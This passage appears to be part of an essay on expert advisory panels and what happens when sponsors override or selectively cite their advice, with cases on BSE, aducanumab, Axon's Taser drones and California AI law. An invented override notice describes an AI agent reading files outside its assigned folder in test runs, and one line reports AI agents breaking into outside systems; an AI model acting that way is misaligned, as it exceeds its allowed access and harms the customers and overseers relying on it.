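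In 2020 the committee considered a tool meant to predict who would commit a first violent offence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had claimed accuracy of up to 75%, but after they found a coding error, the figure fell below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support further work on the tool in that form, and the police never put it into operation. The coding error might well have ended the project anyway. But readers can see what the committee advised and what it knew at the time, while nobody outside OpenAI can see this for the well-being council.

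The committee can only advise on what comes before it. In January 2026 the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, was the source of a mistake in the case for banning Israeli fans from a football match. The police had cited an earlier match that never took place. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains why such tools are hard to oversee. Developers of a specialised system used to have to define the task and measure the errors, but anyone can put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt. A committee may then have no project to review, and the force no advice to answer.

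### Why adoption rates mislead

An adoption rate is the share of recommendations that a sponsor accepts. Sponsors like to quote it because it is simple and usually high, but it gives every recommendation equal weight.

Suppose the imaginary ministry's panel makes ten recommendations about the benefits chatbot. It estimates that together they would prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals of benefits a month:

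| Recommendation | Refusals prevented each month | Ministry's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff check every refusal | 450 | Reject |
| Let claimants reach a person within ten minutes | 250 | Reject |
| Reword the confusing questions | 80 | Accept |
| Translate the help pages | 60 | Accept |
| Enlarge the text | 40 | Accept |
| Log complaints | 35 | Accept |
| Warn claimants that answers may be wrong | 30 | Accept |
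| Train call-centre staff | 25 | Accept |
| Report errors monthly | 20 | Accept |
| Rename the "reject" button | 10 | Accept |

The ministry accepts eight of the ten recommendations and can truthfully announce an adoption rate of 80%. But those eight prevent only 300 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, or 30%. If it had accepted only the first two, its adoption rate would have been 20%, but it would have prevented 70% of the refusals.

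Counting partial acceptance inflates the adoption rate further. Suppose the ministry agrees to check one refusal in ten, chosen at random, and counts the first recommendation as accepted in part. The checks prevent about 45 more refusals. The adoption rate rises to 90%, but the share of refusals prevented rises only to about 35%.

The ministry may still have made the right choice, since the two recommendations it rejected are also the most expensive and the money might do more good elsewhere. The arithmetic shows only that readers need to know which recommendations the ministry rejected.

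When the panel weights recommendations by estimated risk, adding up the separate estimates can count some cases twice, because the effects can overlap. For example, staff who check refusals will catch some of the mistakes that clearer questions would have prevented. The panel should therefore estimate the effect of the whole set and the effect of the part that the sponsor accepted, and give a range for each. It should also publish its method, because it may be tempted to exaggerate the effects of the recommendations it cares about most.

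When a panel votes on whether to launch something, the overall rate of agreement is even less informative. If a panel supports 80 of 100 launches and the company goes ahead with all 100, the company has matched the panel's vote 80% of the time, even if it never read the advice. A better measure is how often the sponsor stops or changes a launch after the panel objects, which in this example is zero.

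A sponsor's acceptance rate can mislead, because a panel can raise it by recommending only what it expects the sponsor to accept. A sponsor that rejects half of a bold panel's advice may end up with a safer product than one that accepts all of a timid panel's advice.

### A proposal to judge the answers

In October 2026 Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed an independent body that would publish which developers' answers hold up. Developers would answer three questions in public:

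- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer would pass only if it named a person, gave a date and a number that someone else could measure, and described a stop that the company had used or tested under independent observation. A company that had done neither could meet the last requirement by admitting it.

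The body would have five to seven members, and no developer or investment fund it judges could hold a seat. It would publish each answer with its verdict and reasons, next to the developer's response, and update its findings every six months. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of their colleagues could remove them.

The proposal is about control over AI systems in general, but its tests also work for a sponsor's reply to a panel. OpenAI's reported statements about adult mode would fail most of them, because they give no measured error rate or decision date and come from spokespeople instead of the person who decided. OpenAI would do better on the fourth test, because it stopped the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most revealing number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which is similar to the rate that panels should ask their sponsors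 for.

The tests are easy enough that a journalist could start applying them now, but they check only whether an answer is complete, not whether it is true. The proposed body would read answers but not inspect models, so a developer could pass by naming a real official, giving a precise date and supplying a false number. Catching that would require access to the company's records. The proposal leaves this to supervisors working inside each developer, who would need a contract and eventually a law.

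The funding also creates a possible conflict of interest. Developers and large investors would pay a levy into a common pool, with no contributor supplying more than 20%. But five contributors could still provide all the money, and each might benefit from lenient judgements. Secure terms for members would help, as would the plan to collect two years' funding before the first verdict. A foundation with no stake in AI companies would be a safer source of money, if one were willing.

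There is also little evidence that the body would change what developers do. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older arrangements, from football referees to bank supervisors, but acknowledge that these are illustrations and don't prove the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. Still, the body would be cheap, and it would close after two years if no developer or fund took part. It seems worth trying, as long as nobody treats a passing answer as a safety certificate.

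The paper suggests that when a company overrides a warning, its record of the decision should name the person who did so. This would not require a new body. The paper recognises that too much personal exposure would push people towards whichever choice is easiest to defend. It therefore proposes that any later review judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warning in writing, even if the decision turned out badly.

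### An override notice

An override notice brings these pieces together on one page. In this invented example, a developer releases a program that edits customers' files, against the advice of its panel:

> Notice of a decision against the Panel's advice, 7 May
>
> 1. Decision: On 14 May the Company will release Fernleigh, an AI agent that edits customers' files without supervision.
> 2. Advice: On 20 April the Panel advised against release, by seven votes to two, until Fernleigh strays outside its assigned folder in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test runs. It had done so in 14 of 1,000. We attach the full advice and the minority's statement. The chair has approved this summary.
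> 3. Answers: (a) Delay the release until Fernleigh meets the limit: rejected. (b) Make Fernleigh ask the customer before it changes, deletes or sends anything outside its folder: accepted, and in place since 2 May. (c) Admit no more than 500 customers for the first 60 days: accepted in part, with a limit of 2,000.
> 4. Reasons: We accept the Panel's measurements. When we repeated the test after making change (b), Fernleigh read files outside its folder in 3 of 1,000 runs, but changed, deleted or sent none of them. We consider that risk acceptable for customers who have been told about it. We also want to release before a competitor does, which affected our choice of date and the number of customers.
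> 5. Evidence: The Panel has seen the logs of both tests. It has not seen our sales forecast, which we used only to choose the date and the number of customers.
> 6. Responsibility: Ruth Adeyemi, Chief Operating Officer, made this decision.
> 7. Reconsideration: We will suspend Fernleigh within one working day if it changes, deletes or sends any file outside its folder without permission, or if it reads such files in more than 5 of any 1,000 monitored runs. We will publish the figures on 20 July, whether or not they are favourable.
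> 8. The Panel's reply: "Three runs in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of almost 9 in 1,000. The Company also tested Fernleigh on its own files, which are tidier than most customers' files. We still advise the Company to delay the release."

The company's lawyers would probably want to delete the sentence about the competitor, but it shows readers that the company considered what it would lose by waiting. If it were deleted, readers would think the whole disagreement was about test results, and the panel might waste weeks asking for another test. Readers can also see that the limit in paragraph 7 is looser than the one the panel asked for, and ask Adeyemi why she chose it.

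## What happens after advice is overridden

Even a well-written override notice rarely settles the disagreement. The panel's members usually still think they are right, and other institutions have to decide whether to rely on the sponsor's judgement or the panel's.

### Routes to later policy

A sponsor that overrides a panel, or quotes it selectively, can change later policy in at least six ways:

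- Resignations and publicity: members leave and explain why, which draws attention to advice that few people had read. The sponsor may retreat to protect its reputation.
- Inquiries and new rules: after something goes wrong, investigators compare what the panel wrote with what the sponsor did, and legislators try to prevent a repeat.
- Refusal elsewhere: an insurer, a foreign regulator or a large customer declines to rely on the sponsor's decision.
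- Return in a weaker form: the sponsor rejects a proposal, then adopts part of it once the argument has cooled or the danger has become more obvious.
- Refusal to serve: experts turn down the next invitation, so the sponsor appoints people who mind less about being ignored.
- Precedent: officials treat the override as normal and rely on it next time.

Refusals to serve are the hardest to study, because an expert who declines by email leaves no public record.

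An override may not have caused the reform that followed it. The reform may already have been under way, or the disaster may have been enough to cause it without the advice. The easiest check is to compare dates, since a report can't have had much influence on a law that legislators had finished before the inquiry reported. It also helps to look at an institution that faced the same facts but hadn't overridden anyone.

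### BSE in Britain

Vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1988 the British government asked a working party led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood what the disease might mean for people and animals. Neither Southwood nor his three colleagues had active research experience with such diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*.

The working party quickly recommended destroying sick cattle instead of letting people eat them, and the government did so from August 1988. In its February 1989 report, the group judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but added that if this judgement was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". The Independent later said this caveat should have led the government to act first and do the research afterwards.

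For years ministers and officials repeated the conclusion without the caveat, and a provisional opinion from four people gradually came to be treated as established science. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

By then the government had taken more precautions than Southwood's working party had recommended. The working party had advised only that makers of baby food avoid certain cattle offal, but in November 1989 ministers banned brain, spinal cord and some other offal from all human food. So this was selective citation rather than a decision to take more risk than the working party had advised.

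The reassuring language still did harm because it made the offal ban look unnecessary to the people who had to apply it. Nick Brown, then agriculture minister, told the Commons that the official inquiry had found significant failures in enforcing the safety measures (Hansard, 2001). He added that ministers had known of civil servants' worries about human health since February 1988 and had not shared them with the public.

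In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led the inquiry, which took almost three years and produced 16 volumes totalling about 4,000 pages (Hansard, 2000). He criticised 26 ministers, officials and advisers but concluded that the vast majority of those involved had sincerely believed BSE was no threat to people, The Independent reported. The Telegraph's *Whitehall condemned over BSE* quotes his description of an approach "whose object was sedation". A Health Foundation summary adds that the government had not lied, although its campaign of reassurance left the public feeling betrayed. People can evidently drop a caveat for years without intending to deceive.

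Phillips also thought the government used panels too readily. The Telegraph reported that he believed officials could have decided, without waiting for Southwood, whether to keep sick cattle out of the food supply. He wanted ministers to consult committees only when they needed the expertise, and to stop treating advice as if it settled policy.

Several reforms followed the crisis, but Phillips can take credit for only some of them. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before he reported. Labour had promised it before the 1997 election, and a deadly outbreak of E. coli in Scotland had strengthened the case for it. The government abolished the agriculture ministry in 2001, after foot-and-mouth disease had damaged its reputation again. The inquiry probably had more influence on the first code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which the government issued in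 December 2001.

Quoting the working party honestly would probably have prevented only some of the deaths, because people had been eating infected beef for years before it reported. The main benefit would have been stricter enforcement after 1989. But the working party had finished its job, so nobody had a duty to correct ministers who misquoted it. A panel's mandate could fix this by giving its former chair the right to correct misquotations for, say, five years after the panel closes.

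### Aducanumab

The drug company Biogen designed aducanumab to remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, because an early analysis suggested they would fail. When it analysed a fuller set of data, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none.

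In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. No members voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on grounds the committee had not considered. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the agency can accept an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. The agency used the fall in amyloid as that measure. At the November meeting, its staff had told the committee that they were not using amyloid this way.

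The FDA had an argument for its decision. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, many of them were willing to accept the uncertainty, and the trials showed clearly that aducanumab removed amyloid. But the agency could have put the new question to the committee before deciding. It also gave Biogen about nine years to complete the confirmatory trial.

Three committee members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA did not withdraw the approval, but the following month it narrowed the drug's label to people with early disease.

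Other institutions did more damage to the drug's prospects. Some large American hospitals declined to give it, and the European Medicines Agency refused approval in December 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage of this kind of drug to clinical trials if the drug had only accelerated approval. Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal investigation blames FDA, Biogen for Aduhelm scandal* slightly overstates this decision by describing it as a refusal to cover aducanumab. Biogen halved the drug's original price of $56,000 a year, lost its chief executive and abandoned the drug in 2024.

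Medicare would probably have restricted the drug even without the resignations. The European regulator, which did not answer to the American committee, reviewed the same trials and also rejected the drug. The price gave Medicare another reason for caution. The committee's vote mattered more as a public record, which made Medicare's decision harder to portray as mere cost-cutting.

Two House of Representatives committees, Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, investigated the approval for 18 months. Their staff report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), describes the FDA's review as atypical. According to Fortune (2022), the investigators called the review "rife with irregularities" and said the agency had collaborated excessively with Biogen. NeurologyLive reported that they counted at least 115 meetings, calls and emails between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July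 2019.

Frequent contact between a regulator and a company is not improper in itself, and a hard scientific problem may require it. Biogen pointed to an internal FDA review that had found no evidence of anything inappropriate, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. More troubling for panels, the agency and the company had jointly written the main briefing document for the November meeting. One of the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the evidence, but his review appeared in an appendix.

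The FDA defended its officials while starting to carry out the investigators' recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

The investigators published their final report on 29 December 2022, the same day President Biden signed a reform of accelerated approval. The report cannot have caused the reform, though the controversy and the investigation may have helped. The law lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and makes it easier to withdraw a drug that fails. Congress had other reasons to act, because several cancer drugs with accelerated approval had stayed on the market after disappointing trials. Some reform was likely anyway, but aducanumab probably made it more urgent.

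The override also became a precedent. In January 2023 the FDA granted accelerated approval to a similar drug, lecanemab, because it reduced amyloid, this time without convening the committee first. But lecanemab also slowed patients' decline in a large trial, and the committee unanimously supported that evidence in June. Medicare had applied its restriction to the whole class of drugs, so many patients had to wait until July for a treatment with much better evidence.

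### Axon's Taser drones

Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not yet reliable enough, and Axon agreed to hold off.

The board then spent more than a year studying a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup's *Axon’s ethics board resigned over Taser-armed drones* (2023). Police would have used the drone only where it might prevent an officer from shooting someone. In May 2022 members voted 8–4 against even a small trial, as they later wrote in a statement quoted by AI News.

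Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, comparing the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered the drone as a response to mass shootings, and members said Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, according to Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022).

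Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022), they objected to the armed drones and the live surveillance cameras that would surround each site. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it. This suggests that they resigned over being bypassed as well as over the drone.

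Axon said the same day that it was halting the project. Smith said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The company might have paused eventually without the resignations, since the announcement had already drawn heavy criticism and an undeveloped drone costs little to postpone. But the 8–4 vote had not stopped Smith, and Axon paused the project within hours of the resignations, so they probably at least hastened the decision.

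The longer-term effect is less clear. Axon formed a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, whose members joined knowing how the company had treated their predecessors. In 2023, Axon bought a maker of military drones. The purchase kept Axon in the business that had worried the old board, but it doesn't mean the company revived the Taser drone, because police use unarmed drones for many ordinary jobs.

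Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial with about 50 officers, using Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the trial early research and said the technology had improved. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had led the old board, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside scrutiny.

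The old board's advice was about the technology of 2019, so the trial did not necessarily contradict it. Better accuracy might have persuaded some of the members who resigned. But by December 2025 they were commenting as outsiders, without the access to tests and plans they would have had on the board.

### California's working group

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have created a state board to oversee them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, Newsom objected to a solution not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He asked the experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a group to advise on a better approach.

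Newsom could not have overridden the group with his veto, because the group did not yet exist. Its advice was later adopted in part.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify". It called for developers to publish more about their safety practices, and argued that publication is often not enough unless outsiders can check the claims. The group took no position on any bill, but it recommended more than a sceptic might have expected, given that Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto.

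The state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The Assembly committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists what legislators had removed to meet opposition. The table compares the group's advice with the law and with what happened the following year:

| What the group favoured | SB 53 in 2025 | Developments in 2026 |
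|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices and test results | Adopted, with the fullest duties on the largest developers | Proposal for the state to set minimum standards |
| Independent assessment | Developers describe any outside checks; mandatory audits from 2030 cut | Laws regulating auditors; proposal to make outside checks mandatory |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Adopted for employees who work on serious risks; contractors cut | Proposal to add contractors and former employees |
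| Reporting incidents | Adopted, usually within 15 days | Proposal to shorten this to 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Publishing how developers get training data and how people use their models | Left out, though another law covers some training data | Not among the main proposals |

SB 53 also omits the legal protection for outside evaluators that the group had recommended. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer under the law.

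Newsom later wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of the experts. This is true, but the law adopted much more of their advice on trusting developers than on verifying what developers say, which a reader could easily miss. The group made this selective use easier by writing general principles. A sponsor can follow part of a principle and claim to have followed all of it, which is harder to do with a specific recommendation such as "require an independent audit every year from 2030".

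Newsom signed two laws on auditing in September 2026. Their authors wanted to stop developers from being the only judges of their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law obliges a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains what they add:

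- AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, and nobody may work on an audit of something they were responsible for at the client within the past 12 months.
- SB 813 creates a voluntary, higher grade of auditor, which the state approves. If a developer is sued over harm from its model, a court may take an audit under the law into account, but the audit does not settle the case.

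Days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws and asked a new group of experts for stronger measures. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The clearest example is the emergency shutdown, or "kill switch". *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the order did not itself require one.

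The resulting recommendations, published in November, include mandatory outside checks throughout a model's development and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 1047, which Newsom rejected, had a weaker shutdown provision that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

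It isn't clear how much of this advice came from the four experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports they drew up the recommendations, but the governor's office says a state agency developed the report after consulting the experts and the state's emergency office. The state could clear this up by publishing the experts' own advice alongside the agency's text.

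Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters. To make auditors less dependent on developers, the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them.

Most of these changes would probably have come in some form without the 2025 working group. Wiener introduced SB 53 before the group published its draft, although he added the main transparency rules after its final report. Both auditing bills also predate the draft. By autumn 2026, AI agents had broken into outside systems, which gave Newsom a more pressing reason to act than a report from the previous year. The group seems to have mainly influenced the design of SB 53, and it gave legislators who wanted verification a respectable source to cite.

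Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

### What members can do after an override

A member who disagrees with an override can reply publicly. This is quick, and it works best when the sponsor has misdescribed the advice, because the member can correct the record without reopening the decision. But it loses some of the sponsor's trust, and a sponsor that expects its advisers to object in the press may show the panel less unfinished work. Members can also lose their positions, as David Nutt did after defending advice that his council had already published. The least risky reply comes from the chair and sticks to the published text.

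Publishing a dissent is useful when the sponsor relies on a conclusion that some of the panel rejected. It also preserves the argument for later. The FDA statistician who disagreed about aducanumab did not prevent its approval, but anyone reviewing the decision could see that the weaknesses in the evidence were known beforehand. However, a sponsor may use a dissent to portray the panel as hopelessly divided. Dissenting members should finish theirs before the decision if they can, since one published after an accident looks like hindsight.

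Alerting a regulator or legislature brings in someone who can demand documents or order a change. Members of the EU's scientific panel can do this formally through a qualified alert. In California, SB 53 shields a developer's employees who assess or manage serious risks, but not its outside advisers. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but an ignored warning is not yet an incident. A member bound by a confidentiality agreement should therefore take legal advice before sending anything. Members can avoid much of this difficulty if their mandate names the regulators they may contact.

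Resignation is the easiest objection for the public to understand. It stops the sponsor from citing the member's continued presence as support, and it frees the member to speak about anything that isn't confidential. But a member can resign only once, and loses access to the papers and to the people who make the next decision. Resignation also gives the sponsor a vacancy to fill without dismissing anyone, whereas Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had to dismiss an entire vaccine committee to create vacancies.

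### Resigning or staying

Suppose a member of the imaginary ministry's panel opposes the launch of the benefits chatbot. She expects the ministry to bring the panel twelve more projects and thinks her presence will improve two of them. She values stopping the chatbot as much as improving ten ordinary projects. If resigning alone has a 5% chance of stopping it, she can expect to gain the equivalent of half an improved project by leaving and lose up to two, so she should stay.

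A joint resignation can change the answer. Suppose the full panel would improve six of the twelve projects, and a weaker replacement would improve two. If most members leave together, four fewer projects are improved. But if their departure has a 60% chance of stopping the chatbot, the expected gain is equivalent to improving six projects, so resigning looks better.

These numbers are invented, and members tend to overestimate both how much attention a resignation will get and how much influence they have by staying. The record is also biased, because newspapers covered the Axon resignations, while many advisers have probably left other panels unnoticed. But the example shows that members should talk to each other before anyone resigns and consider who would replace anyone who leaves.

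Whether members should stay on a panel after an override also depends on how the sponsor handled their advice. If the sponsor publishes the advice, answers it honestly and decides otherwise, members will usually do more good by staying to advise on later decisions. If the sponsor hides the advice, misquotes it or breaks a promise to consult, staying is harder to justify because the sponsor may treat future advice the same way. A decision that would put people in serious danger can justify leaving even if the sponsor followed every rule.

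Timing limits what a resignation can achieve. Axon's board members left while the drone was still a plan. The three FDA advisers left after the approval, when they could best hope to influence the hospitals and insurers that hadn't yet decided whether to use or cover the drug. A member who means to resign over a launch should normally tell the sponsor privately a few days beforehand and name the change that would make her stay. If she bluffs, the sponsor will take her next warning less seriously.

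A panel member's resignation letter is most useful if it includes the date of her advice, what the sponsor did instead and which commitment the sponsor broke. She can add her opinion of the chatbot, but journalists and legislators can check the dates more easily.
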